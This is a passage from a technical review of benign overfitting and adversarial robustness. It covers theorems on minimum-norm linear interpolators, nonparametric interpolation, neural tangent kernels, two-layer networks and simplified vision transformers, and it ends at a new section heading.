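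The noise condition is easy to meet. In the example, $T/n$ is 0.001. Noise with that variance, a thousandth of the signal's, adds 1 to the squared norm, the same as the squared norm of the true weights.

Hao and Zhang use this condition to explain why their theorem does not contradict *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021), which proves that adversarially trained classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal robust risk. Hao and Zhang attribute the difference to a low noise level. The task also matters, since a growing norm alone does not harm a classifier.

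### What a ridge penalty can repair

In the worked example, a small ridge penalty removes nearly all the robust risk. With $\lambda=0.01$ on the mean squared error, the squared length of the weak weights falls from 100 to about 0.8, and the robust risk falls from 1.03 to about 0.02. The standard risk stays at about 0.0002.

Adversarial training would help too. It returns the minimum-norm interpolator on these data only for training attacks smaller than about 0.009, according to the formula in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. Against an attack of size 0.1, the interpolator has a training loss of about 1.01, compared with 0.16 for the true weights, so training would not return the interpolator.

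Hao and Zhang nevertheless prove that ridge regression faces a trade-off on some data. Write $\hat w_\lambda$ for the ridge solution and $\hat w_0$ for the interpolator. Under extra conditions, their Theorem 2 states that for every $\lambda>0$, as $n$ grows,

$$\frac{R(\hat w_\lambda)}{\|w^*\|_2^2\,R(\hat w_0)}+\frac{R_\epsilon(\hat w_\lambda)}{\epsilon^2}\to\infty .$$

For true weights of fixed length, either the robust risk diverges, or the standard risk becomes infinitely many times larger than the interpolator's.

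The proof considers three ranges of the penalty $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below $T/n$, the shrinkage from the tail outweighs the penalty, and the norm of the weights stays about as large as the interpolator's. If $\lambda$ exceeds the largest variance $\mu_1$, the penalty suppresses even the direction with the most variance, and the standard risk no longer tends to zero. If $\lambda$ is between these values, reducing the norm also discards signal in directions of moderate variance.

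The extra conditions ensure that those directions contain signal worth keeping. The variances and the true weights must both fall off slowly from one direction to the next, and the noise must not be large enough to hide the signal. The worked example doesn't meet these conditions because its whole signal lies in one direction. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that when either the variances or the weights fall off quickly, a model that uses only the first few directions can be both accurate and robust, but they object that choosing the cut-off requires knowing the covariance. A ridge penalty requires no cut-off, though, and it works well in the example.

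The theorem is also weaker than the paper's summary of it, according to which the two risks cannot both be small. The first term is a ratio, so it can diverge while $R(\hat w_\lambda)$ itself tends to zero. This happens in the paper's own first example, where the variances are close to $1/i$, the squared true weights are $1/(i\log^2(i+1))$ and the noise variance is $n^{-1/4}$. The interpolator's squared norm grows at least like $n^{1/4}$. With the penalty $\lambda=n^{-3/8}$, however, noise contributes at most about

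$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i\|x_i\|_2^2}{(n\lambda)^2}\approx n^{-1/4}\cdot\frac{n^{3/2}}{n^{5/4}}=1$$

to the squared norm, and the signal contributes at most $\|w^*\|_2^2$. The robust risk therefore stays bounded, and Hao and Zhang's upper bound on the standard risk still tends to zero at this penalty. The trade-off is in the speed of convergence: the standard risk is larger than the interpolator's by a factor of at least order $n^{1/8}$, which is about 6 for a million examples. Someone worried about attacks might well accept that.

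### More parameters and wide networks

Hao and Zhang present their result as disproving a natural conjecture from earlier work, that overparameterisation with benign overfitting should improve robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, had proved that a model with $p$ parameters needs a steep slope somewhere if it fits noisy data more closely than the noise level. For an exact fit, and up to logarithmic factors, the steepest slope is at least of order

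$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

for inputs of length about 1. A smooth exact fit therefore requires about $nd$ parameters, far more than the $n$ that suffice for exact fitting alone.

This is a lower bound, so it does not guarantee that a model with enough parameters will be smooth. It is also consistent with Hao and Zhang's theorem. A linear model has one parameter per input dimension, so $p=d$ however many features we add, and the bound stays at order $\sigma\sqrt n$. In the worked example, with its million weak features, $\sigma\sqrt n$ is 10, equal to the length of the interpolator's weights.

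Hao and Zhang extend their result to neural networks, which can have many parameters per input dimension, using the neural tangent kernel model. This model describes very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, so the output is approximately linear in the change of the weights and gradient descent finds the exact fit closest to the starting point. For a network with one hidden layer and ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), they again prove that the standard risk tends to zero while $R_\epsilon/\epsilon^2$ tends to infinity.

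The result requires the number of hidden neurons to be much larger than the square of the input dimension. In the paper's example, the input dimension is $n^2$ for $n$ training examples, so 1,000 examples require far more than a trillion neurons. The lower bound on the robust risk grows like $n^{1/5}$ in that example, so increasing $n$ from a thousand to a million raises the bound only fourfold.

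The result also depends on the activation function. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, defined sensitivity as the length of the model's gradient at a test input times the length of that input. For neural tangent kernel models with an even activation, such as $x^2$, they proved that sensitivity is at most of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to a logarithmic factor. These models therefore become robust once they have somewhat more than $nd$ parameters, even if they fit noisy responses exactly.

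Random-feature models, which train only the output layer, behave differently. Bombari and colleagues proved that if the activation has a non-zero average slope and $n$ is smaller than about $d^{3/2}$, fitting noise makes the sensitivity grow at least like $n^{1/6}$, no matter how many neurons the model has. In their simulations of neural tangent kernel models with the activation $x^2$, the sensitivity kept falling as the models grew, but with $\tanh$ it levelled off at a value about ten times higher.

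A likely reason is that an even activation removes the part of the model that is linear in the inputs. Hao and Zhang's proof for ReLU networks approximates the kernel by a linear one plus simple corrections, and the linear part fits noise much as ordinary regression does. Noise and width alone therefore do not determine whether a network that fits its training data exactly is robust.

### Two meanings of "not robust"

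Hao and Zhang remark that, without noise, the interpolator is a projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs and so is "always robust to adversarial attacks". Donhauser and colleagues proved that interpolation hurts robustness even without noise. The two statements are compatible because their standards for robustness differ.

Hao and Zhang call a model non-robust if its robust risk diverges while that of the true weights stays bounded. The noise-free interpolator never has a larger norm than $w^*$, so it counts as robust under this definition whenever its standard risk is bounded. Donhauser and colleagues instead compare the interpolator with a penalised model. A bounded risk can still be higher than necessary. At $d/n=8$, for example, a ridge penalty lowers it from 1.09 to 1.00.

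The two papers also study different inputs, and this difference matters as much as noise does. Donhauser and colleagues give every direction variance 1 and keep $d/n$ fixed. Overfitting is not benign in that setting, because there is never enough data to learn the true rule. Noise adds $\sigma^2/(d/n-1)$ to the squared norm, which is only 0.03 for $d/n=8$ and $\sigma^2=0.2$, so it does not make the norm diverge. The norm diverges only when there is noise and the tail variance is small compared with $n$.

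Removing the noise from the worked example makes the interpolator robust by both standards. Its weight on the strong feature is $1{,}000/1{,}001$, and its weak weights have a squared length of about 0.001. At $\epsilon=0.1$ its robust risk is almost exactly 0.01, the robust risk of the true weights, and a ridge penalty would only increase it. The interpolator recovers almost all of the true rule here, so it avoids the noise-free harm found by Donhauser and colleagues, which arises when the interpolator misses much of that rule.

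The choice of attack matters less. Hao and Zhang's adversary can perturb along $w^*$, while the one in Donhauser and colleagues' regression cannot. But in the worked example, nearly all of the interpolator's excess length is orthogonal to $w^*$, so restricting the adversary to consistent perturbations lowers the robust risk only from 1.03 to 1.02.

Both results concern only the minimum-norm interpolator, but every other linear interpolator has at least as large a norm. The robust risk under attacks in any direction is at least $\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$, so on noisy data it diverges for all of them. A more robust exact fit would have to be non-linear. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* examines this possibility for inputs with a fixed number of dimensions.

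## Exact fitting by any method in a fixed number of dimensions

When the number of dimensions is fixed, non-linear models also cannot fit noisy responses exactly and stay robust. A function that passes through every training response reproduces the noise at every training input, so an adversary can exploit that noise just by moving a test input to one of those points. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Jingfu Peng and Yuhong Yang use this to bound the robust risk of all interpolators, whatever algorithm produced them.

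### The best robust risk without exact fitting

The inputs lie in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, with a density bounded above and below by positive constants. The dimension $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows. Each response is $f^*(x)$ plus independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where $f^*$ is an unknown function of smoothness $\beta$. For $\beta\le1$, this means $f^*$ changes by at most $L\|x-z\|_2^\beta$ between any two inputs $x$ and $z$. Larger values of $\beta$ also limit how fast the derivatives change. The adversary may move a test input $x$ to any point $x'$ of the cube within distance $\epsilon$, and the robust risk of an estimator $\hat f$ is the expected value of the largest squared error $(\hat f(x')-f^*(x))^2$ the adversary can cause. These perturbations are inconsistent, so even $f^*$ has a positive robust risk.

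Results in this setting are usually rates, which describe how the risk scales with $n$ and $\epsilon$ and ignore constant factors. The minimax rate is the one that the best estimator achieves on the hardest $f^*$ of the given smoothness. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, proved that the minimax rate for the robust risk is

$$\epsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

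The first term reflects how much the true function can change within the adversary's reach, and the second is the minimax rate for the standard risk. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) had already found this two-part form for the largest error over all inputs.

Their estimator divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial to the training examples around each cell. For a large attack, they widen the region used for each fit in proportion to $\epsilon$, so that every prediction averages the noise over a region about as wide as the attack.

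An estimator can have a low standard risk but a high robust risk, even when the attack is tiny. Suppose $f^*=0$ on the interval $[0,1]$, and an estimator predicts 0 everywhere except at about $e^n$ equally spaced points, where it predicts 1. A random test input hits one of these points with probability zero, so the standard risk is zero. But an adversary who can move inputs by up to $e^{-n}$ can always reach one, so the robust risk is 1.

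### A spike at every noisy response

Exact fitting creates bad points of this kind at the training inputs. Peng and Yang consider all estimators that fit every training response to within a tolerance $\delta$, where $\delta=0$ means exact interpolation. The best robust rate in this class is

$$\epsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}+\int_{[0,1]^d}\mathbb E\max_{i:\,\|x_i-x\|\le\epsilon}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx.$$

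Here $\xi_i$ is the noise in response $i$, and $(a)_+$ equals $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The extra term is the average, over test inputs $x$, of the largest squared noise value within reach, after subtracting the tolerance. If no training input is within reach, the maximum counts as zero.

The proof that no estimator can avoid this term is short:

1. Let $f^*=0$. Each training response is then pure noise, so $|\hat f(x_i)|\ge|\xi_i|-\delta$ at every training input.
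2. From a test input $x$, the adversary can move to any training input within distance $\epsilon$ and chooses the one with the largest noise.
3. The squared error there is at least $(|\xi_i|-\delta)_+^2$, and averaging over $x$ gives the extra term.

Setting $f^*=0$ only simplifies the algebra. For any other smooth $f^*$, the error at the chosen training input differs from the noise by at most the change in $f^*$ over a distance $\epsilon$.

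To show that some interpolators achieve the rate, Peng and Yang start from a good estimator and change its values only at the training inputs, just enough to meet the tolerance. They also construct continuous and even smooth versions, in which each change fades out within a tiny neighbourhood of the input. The graph of such a function follows $f^*$ closely but has a narrow spike at each noisy response.

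The width of the spikes determines the standard risk. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves that common kernels, including those that describe very wide ReLU networks, make the spikes too wide. Each spike causes a constant error over a volume of about $1/n$, so the $n$ spikes together keep the standard risk from going to zero. Much narrower spikes avoid this. *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression* (2022) constructs a continuous interpolator whose standard risk falls at the best possible rate, by giving each training example a weight that becomes infinite as the test input approaches it. But narrowing a spike does not lower its peak, and the adversary can move the test input exactly to the peak.

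### How closely the model fits

The size of the extra term depends on the tolerance $\delta$. The largest of $n$ normal noise values is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is $3.7\sigma$ for 1,000 examples. When $\delta$ exceeds a suitable multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, so little noise exceeds the tolerance that the extra term does not affect the rate. For 1,000 examples with $d=1$ and $\beta=2$, the proof requires $\delta$ to exceed about $5\sigma$. Peng and Yang call this the low interpolation regime, but it hardly counts as overfitting, because the true function almost always fits the data to within $\delta$.

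In the moderate regime, $\delta$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, for example like $(\log n)^{1/4}$. In this regime, the robust risk can no longer shrink at a polynomial rate in $n$ once $\epsilon$ reaches about $n^{-1/d}$.

The high regime covers tolerances up to a constant multiple of $\sigma$ and includes exact fitting. In this regime, the extra term is of order $n\epsilon^d$ for small attacks. It no longer shrinks to zero as $n$ grows once $\epsilon$ is about $n^{-1/d}$, and it grows like $\log(n\epsilon^d)$ when $n\epsilon^d$ exceeds a multiple of $\log n$. A model that always predicts 0 has bounded robust risk, so it does better than every interpolator once $n\epsilon^d$ is large enough.

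The critical size $n^{-1/d}$ is roughly the distance between neighbouring training inputs. A ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains on the order of $n\epsilon^d$ training inputs, so an attack smaller than $n^{-1/d}$ usually cannot reach one.

Exact fitting greatly reduces the attack size an estimator can tolerate. For $n=1{,}000$, $d=1$ and $\beta=2$, and ignoring constants, the best estimator keeps its standard rate for attacks up to about $n^{-2/5}\approx0.06$. An exact fit loses that rate once $\epsilon$ exceeds about $n^{-9/5}$, or four millionths, and its risk stops converging at about 0.001. For $\beta>1$, *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* gives a threshold of $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ for the best estimator, which does not follow from the rate in the same paper. The 2025 paper gives the correct value, $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$.

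### More data and more dimensions

With exact fitting, more training data can raise the robust risk. We can calculate by how much if the inputs are uniformly distributed and the adversary may change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. Away from the edges of the cube, the average number of training inputs within reach is $m=n(2\epsilon)^d$, and the extra term for an exact fit is close to

$$\sigma^2\int_0^\infty 2s\,\Big(1-e^{-2m\Phi(-s)}\Big)\,ds,$$

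where the bracket is the probability that some noise value within reach exceeds $s\sigma$ in size. For an attack of 0.05, this gives the following values in multiples of the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

| Dimensions | Inputs within reach, $n=1{,}000$ | Extra risk, $n=1{,}000$ | Extra risk, $n=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7.7 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.7 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.85 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 3.7 |
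| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

With a larger training set, the adversary can reach more noisy responses, and the worst of them is further from the truth. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. In one dimension the risk grows only logarithmically, much more slowly than the diverging risk of the high-dimensional linear models in the previous section. But in four or five dimensions, a hundred times more data turns a negligible extra risk into a large one.

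Extra dimensions have the opposite effect because they spread the training inputs out. In the table, each additional dimension cuts the number of inputs within reach to a tenth. This "blessing of dimensionality" applies only to the extra term, since the function becomes harder to learn as dimensions are added. For $\beta=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, the standard rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ rises from 0.01 in one dimension to 0.14 in five.

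The effect of dimension also limits what the theory can explain about deep networks. Peng and Yang conclude that overparameterised networks are "fundamentally incapable" of robustness if they nearly interpolate their training data. Their result covers networks of any architecture whose mean squared training error is below a multiple of $\sigma^2/n$. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.996, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Typical attacks on these images change each pixel by about 0.03 and would almost never reach another training image. Spikes at individual noisy examples can therefore explain the fragility of image networks only if they are wide or the images lie close to a set of much lower dimension.

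### Simulations and a test on cars

Peng and Yang tested their theory in one dimension, where the effect should be strongest. In their Case 1, the true function is $x^3-x$, the inputs are uniform on $[-2,2]$ and the noise has variance 0.5. The table shows the median loss over 100 repetitions with 80 training examples.

| Method | No attack | Attack of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomials | 0.072 | 0.158 |
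| Local polynomials, adjusted to fit within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Local polynomials, adjusted to fit within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Interpolating kernel | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods make the same predictions except at the training inputs, so their losses under attack differ only because of how closely they fit the noise. The true function would have a loss of about 0.06 under this attack, which accounts for much of the increase for plain local polynomials.

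The interpolating kernel gives each training example an infinite weight at its own input. It is nearly as accurate as local polynomials on ordinary inputs but about five times worse under attack. An attack of size 0.05 can reach two training inputs on average, and the formula above then gives an extra term of 0.73. Spikes at noisy responses therefore account for most of the kernel's loss of 0.827 under attack.

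The minimum-norm network has one hidden layer and fits all the responses with the smallest possible weights. It does badly even without an attack, so narrow spikes are not its only problem. Its losses also vary widely between repetitions, with a standard error of 2.155 for the loss under attack.

The simulations also show the curse of sample size. In Case 2, where the true function is $x+\cos 3x$ and the attack has size 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples lowered the median loss of local polynomials from 0.191 to 0.121. The loss of the interpolating kernel rose from 1.233 to 2.246. The extra terms predicted by the formula, 1.17 and 2.20, account for nearly all of the kernel's loss at both sample sizes.

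In a test on real data, the researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars. They used 300 cars for training and 92 for testing, and repeated the random split 100 times. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the median standard error rose by 14% between epochs 30 and 1,000, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under an attack that changed each input by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the robust error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The robust error was lowest at epoch 20 and the standard error at epoch 30.

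With all seven predictors, the robust error rose less relative to the standard error. This agrees with the predicted effect of dimension but is weak evidence for it, because the added predictors also carried information about fuel economy. The true function and the noise are unknown here, so we cannot compare the errors with the formula as we did in the simulations.

### Stopping kernel regression early

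The network in the car test was most robust before it had fitted all its training data. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved a matching result for very wide ReLU networks in the neural tangent kernel model, which amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. Training starts from the zero function and uses gradient descent with infinitely small steps on unperturbed inputs. Training time $t$ corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

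They measure the smoothness of $f^*$ by a number $s$, which is roughly how many derivatives have a finite mean square. The best robust rate has the same form as before, $\epsilon^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. For $s>d/2$, training achieves this rate if it stops at

$$t^*=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}.$$

At this time, the function fits most of the signal, but its norm is still bounded. This norm measures how much a function varies, so bounding it limits how far an adversary can move the predictions.

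The stopping time does not depend on the attack size, so the time that gives the best rate for ordinary accuracy also gives the best rate for robustness, without adversarial training or knowledge of $\epsilon$. Because of constant factors, stopping sooner can still be better under attack, as in the car test.

If training continues without end, it reaches the interpolator with the smallest norm in the kernel's function space. The robust risk of this interpolator is at least a constant times $\log(n\epsilon^d)$ once $n\epsilon^d$ is large. Hou and colleagues prove this for any bounded true function, while the minimax results concern the worst function in a class. The same lower bound holds at every finite time

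$$t>n^{1+6/d}.$$

These two times are far apart. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and $f^*$ is just smooth enough to belong to the kernel's function space, which means $s=(d+1)/2$. The optimal stopping time is then about 100 in one dimension and 43 in five dimensions. The theorem guarantees harm only after time $10^{21}$ in one dimension and about four million in five dimensions.

The second time is so long because the proof requires the model to have fitted even the two closest training inputs separately. Hou and colleagues show that the slowest part of the fit proceeds at a rate proportional to the distance between those two inputs. This distance is typically about $n^{-2/d}$, so a time slightly longer than $n^{1+2/d}$ should usually be enough. For 1,000 examples in one dimension, that is still about a billion.

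In experiments, the risk rose much sooner. Hou and colleagues computed the exact kernel solution over time for a noisy sine wave in one dimension, a similar function in five dimensions, and medical records of diabetes patients with ten variables. The risk first fell and then rose in all three cases, with and without an attack. The rise was steep for the sine wave, while the risk levelled off in the other two cases. A separate network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained on ten noisy examples, developed visible peaks exactly at the noisy responses.

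Designing the kernel for benign overfitting doesn't solve the problem. Haas and colleagues add a small, very narrow component to an ordinary kernel, so that the interpolator fits the noise with thin spikes and its standard risk goes to zero. Hou and colleagues proved that the interpolator's robust risk still has the same growing lower bound after time $n^{1+6/d}$.

They also tried to repair the overfitted model after training by discarding its most extreme predictions over randomly shifted copies of each test input and averaging the rest. This was less reliable than stopping training early. It kept the risk stable in one dimension, even after a training time of a million, but worked poorly in five dimensions and on the diabetes data.

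### When the responses have no noise

When the responses are noise-free, every $\xi_i$ is zero, so $(|\xi_i|-\delta)_+$ is zero for every tolerance $\delta$ and the extra term in the minimax rate disappears. The upper bound of Peng and Yang still applies, so some exact fits achieve the rate $\epsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$.

This is a modest standard for noise-free data, since it is the best rate for noisy data. In *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025) calculated how the best standard risk depends on the noise level. Without noise, the squared error in their setting falls like $n^{-2\beta/d}$ for functions whose derivatives have at least a finite mean square. With $d=1$ and $\beta=2$, that is $n^{-4}$, compared with $n^{-4/5}$ for noisy data.

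A direct argument shows that exact fitting also does little harm under attack. Suppose $f^*$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs, and choose any interpolator $g$ with the same property. At least one exists, since $f^*$ itself interpolates noise-free data. Let $h$ be the largest distance from any point of the cube to the nearest training input. Then

$$|g(x')-f^*(x)|\le|g(x')-f^*(x')|+|f^*(x')-f^*(x)|\le 2Lh+L\epsilon.$$

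The term $2Lh$ arises because $g$ and $f^*$ agree at the training input nearest to $x'$, and each can change by at most $Lh$ between that input and $x'$. For random inputs, $h$ shrinks roughly like $(\log n/n)^{1/d}$. The remaining term, $L\epsilon$, is an error that even the true function can have under this attack. *Random points are optimal for the approximation of Sobolev functions* (2020) similarly bounds the error of approximating a function from exact values in terms of distances to the nearest sample point.

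Kernel regression can then also be run to convergence safely. For the neural tangent kernel, Hou and colleagues show that the mean squared change in predictions under attack is at most a constant times $\epsilon^2$ times the squared norm of the fitted function. If $f^*$ belongs to the kernel's function space, the minimum-norm interpolator of noise-free data never has a larger norm than $f^*$, as in linear regression. Its robust risk therefore stays within a constant factor of the sum of its standard risk and $\epsilon^2$. This guarantee fails on noisy data because the norm has to grow to fit the noise.

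Donhauser and colleagues found that exact fitting does hurt robustness on noise-free data when $d$ grows in proportion to $n$. In that setting, the training inputs never fill the space. Placing an input within 0.1 of every point in each coordinate takes at least $5^d$ inputs, which is 25 in two dimensions and almost ten million in ten. At $d/n=8$, the inputs do not even span all the directions, so the minimum-norm interpolator inevitably gets most of the true weights wrong. An adversary can exploit this error however much data there is, as long as $d/n$ stays the same. In a fixed number of dimensions, the corresponding error is the term $2Lh$, which goes to zero.

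Rates also don't capture moderate differences, such as the gain from a ridge penalty in linear regression at $d/n=8$. An interpolator with the best possible rate could therefore be less robust than a regularised model at any given sample size. Hou and colleagues leave open the robust risk of kernel regression when $d$ grows with $n$.

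## Settings where exact fitting does no harm to robustness

A classifier can fit wrong training labels exactly and still be nearly as robust as possible. Chen and colleagues proved this for adversarially trained linear classifiers when the inputs form two well-separated clusters in very high dimension. Later papers extended the result to two-layer networks and simplified vision transformers. In this section, perturbations are inconsistent unless stated otherwise.

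### Two clusters with some wrong labels

The cluster centres are $\mu$ and $-\mu$. An input with correct label $y$ equals $y\mu$ plus a noise vector whose $d$ coordinates are independent, have mean 0 and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. A fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong in both the training and test data, so no classifier can have a risk much below $\eta$.

The adversary can change each input by at most $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm. After enough steps of gradient descent, the robust risk is, with high probability, at most about

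$$\eta+\exp\left(-c\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2-4\epsilon\|\mu\|_*}{(C'+\epsilon)\sqrt d}-\kappa\epsilon\right)^2\right),$$

provided the expression in the large brackets is positive. Here $c$ and $C'$ are constants and $\|\mu\|_*$ is the dual norm. The factor $\kappa$ is 1 for $p\le2$ and $d^{1/2-1/p}$ for larger $p$, which gives $\sqrt d$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Without the term $\kappa\epsilon$, the formula bounds the standard risk.

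The theorem has four main conditions, where $C$ is a large constant that the paper does not specify:

- **Separation:** $\|\mu\|_2^2$ is at least $C\log n$ and at least $C\epsilon\|\mu\|_*$.
- **Dimension:** $d$ is at least $Cn\|\mu\|_2^2$ and at least $Cn^2\log n$.
- **Noise rate:** $\eta$ is below $1/C$.
- **Attack size:** $\epsilon$ is below a constant and small enough that some linear classifier fits all the perturbed training data.

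The bound approaches $\eta$ only if $\|\mu\|_2$ grows faster than $d^{1/4}$, while the dimension condition keeps $\|\mu\|_2$ below $\sqrt d$. In 100,000 dimensions, these two limits are about 18 and 316, ignoring constants. The size of an $\ell_\infty$ attack must also be well below $\|\mu\|_2^2/d$.

### How the classifier memorises a wrong label

Suppose we have 100 training examples in 100,000 dimensions, with standard normal noise and $\|\mu\|_2=30$, and 10 of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier takes as its weights the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. We scale the weights to length 1 so that the noise in a new input's score has standard deviation 1.

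A mislabelled training example raises the score for its wrong label by about 25. The other 99 examples lower that score by about 18, because most examples in its cluster have the opposite label. The score remains positive, at about 7, so the classifier fits the wrong label.

The same example moves the score of a fresh input by only about 0.23 ± 0.08 in the wrong direction. The effect is small because a noise vector's product with itself is about 100,000, while its product with another noise vector is typically about 300. The 90 correctly labelled examples each move the fresh score by 0.23 in the right direction. Altogether, a fresh input lies about 18 standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary.

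The maximum-margin classifier gives the wrongly labelled examples about 2.2 times as much weight as the others. This puts every training example at a distance of about 38 from the boundary, and a typical new input about 14 from it on the correct side. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ attack produces the same classifier. At test time, an attack of length 5 still leaves a typical input 9 standard deviations from the boundary, so it causes almost no errors.

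The proof by Chen and colleagues works in much the same way. They show that the losses on any two training examples stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training, so no example with a wrong label can dominate the updates. If few labels are wrong, the weights therefore keep a large component along $\mu$.

Larger attacks can still make overfitting harmful. Under an attack of length 15, the maximum-margin classifier would misclassify about 74% of fresh inputs, judged by their correct labels. The simple sum, which a very heavy ridge penalty would produce, would misclassify about 0.1%. Both classifiers fit every training label, so the damage comes from maximising the smallest margin, which gives the wrong labels more influence.

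Chen and colleagues tested the theorem on 50 training examples with 10% wrong labels and up to 2,500 dimensions. When $\|\mu\|_2$ was $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, both risks fell steadily towards 10% as $d$ grew. When $\|\mu\|_2$ was $d^{0.2}$, they fell at first and then rose. The training error was zero in every case.

They also adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 pictures. Overfitting was much milder when they kept only the pictures that fitted a Gaussian mixture model well, and essentially harmless when the task was to tell aeroplanes from cars. But this filter probably also removes unusual and ambiguous pictures, so the experiment does not show that the cluster structure reduced the overfitting.

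### Two-layer networks

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, including ReLU networks. They question Chen and colleagues' earlier claim for linear models because Chen and colleagues did not show that the robust training error is small. However, Chen and colleagues assume that some linear classifier fits all the perturbed data, so training converges to the robust max-margin classifier, which also fits all the perturbed data.

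The inputs again form two clusters, with $d$ at least of order $n^2$ and few wrong labels. The network starts from very small random weights, and only its first layer trains. It classifies every training example correctly after a single step, and its training then stays close to ordinary training. The robust training error is zero, and the robust test error is close to the share of wrong labels if the $\ell_2$ attack is well below

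$$\|\mu\|_2^2\sqrt{n/d}.$$

This limit rises with the number of examples, whereas the bound of Chen and colleagues does not depend on that number. Wang and colleagues also proved that every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% once the attack reaches $\|\mu\|_2$, because the adversary can then move both cluster centres to the origin. The theorems do not show whether exact fitting is harmful for attacks between the two limits.

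In simulations with 100 training examples and 10% wrong labels, the robust test error approached 10% while the robust training loss went to zero. Some of these runs used only 1,000 dimensions, far below $n^2=10{,}000$, so the dimension condition may be stricter than necessary.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proved that ordinary training of two-layer ReLU networks on clustered data gives networks that generalise well but are not robust. Much more robust networks of the same kind exist, so the weakness comes from the solution that training selects. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) showed that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version makes the trained network robust on such data.

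### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and weights each patch using a mechanism called attention. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version with one attention layer and a fixed linear output layer.

Each input has $M$ patches. The first is one of two perpendicular signal vectors of length $\|\mu\|_2$, depending on the label, and the others contain only normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. No labels are wrong, so overfitting here can only mean memorising the noise patches. The adversary can change every patch by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to $\tau$. The result depends on $\tau$ and on the signal-to-noise ratio $\mathrm{SNR}=\|\mu\|_2/(\sigma\sqrt d)$:

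- **Small attacks**, up to about $\|\mu\|_2/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the width of the attention layer. Attention learns to concentrate on the signal patch. The model fits the perturbed training data and generalises well if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least a constant.
- **Moderate attacks**, up to a constant fraction of $\|\mu\|_2$. The attack stops attention from learning, so all patches keep nearly equal weight and the model becomes linear. It can still generalise well, but training takes $M$ times as long, and $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ must be at least of order 1 divided by the target training loss.
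- **Large attacks**, of at least $\|\mu\|_2$. Every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

For small and moderate attacks, the robust test error is at most $\exp(-C(\|\mu\|_2-\tau)^2/\sigma^2)$ for some constant $C$. This bound cannot hold for all $\tau$ up to $\|\mu\|_2$, because the two signals are perpendicular and an adversary with $\tau=0.71\|\mu\|_2$ can move both to the point halfway between them. No classifier can then exceed 50% accuracy.

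An experiment with two patches per input showed the three kinds of behaviour. At $\tau=0.02\|\mu\|_2$, attention concentrated on the signal and the training loss went to zero. At $\tau=0.1\|\mu\|_2$, the loss still went to zero, but attention stayed nearly uniform. At $\tau=0.5\|\mu\|_2$, the loss did not fall.

Zhang and colleagues explain this failure with their theorem on large attacks, but that theorem covers only attacks of size $\|\mu\|_2$ or larger. A more likely reason is that a model with uniform attention adds up the changes to both patches, so it cannot resist attacks larger than about $0.35\|\mu\|_2$. A classifier that read only the first patch could resist attacks up to $0.71\|\mu\|_2$.

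In other synthetic tests, with 2 to 22 training examples of 16 patches each, accuracy rose sharply once $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ passed a constant. Zhang and colleagues also added noise to images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Both standard and robust accuracy rose with more images and less noise, including when they trained only the last attention layer of a full-size transformer. But almost any learning method would show this pattern. Comparing these models with regularised ones would have tested more directly whether exact fitting did harm.

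### Clusters and a cloud cut by a boundary

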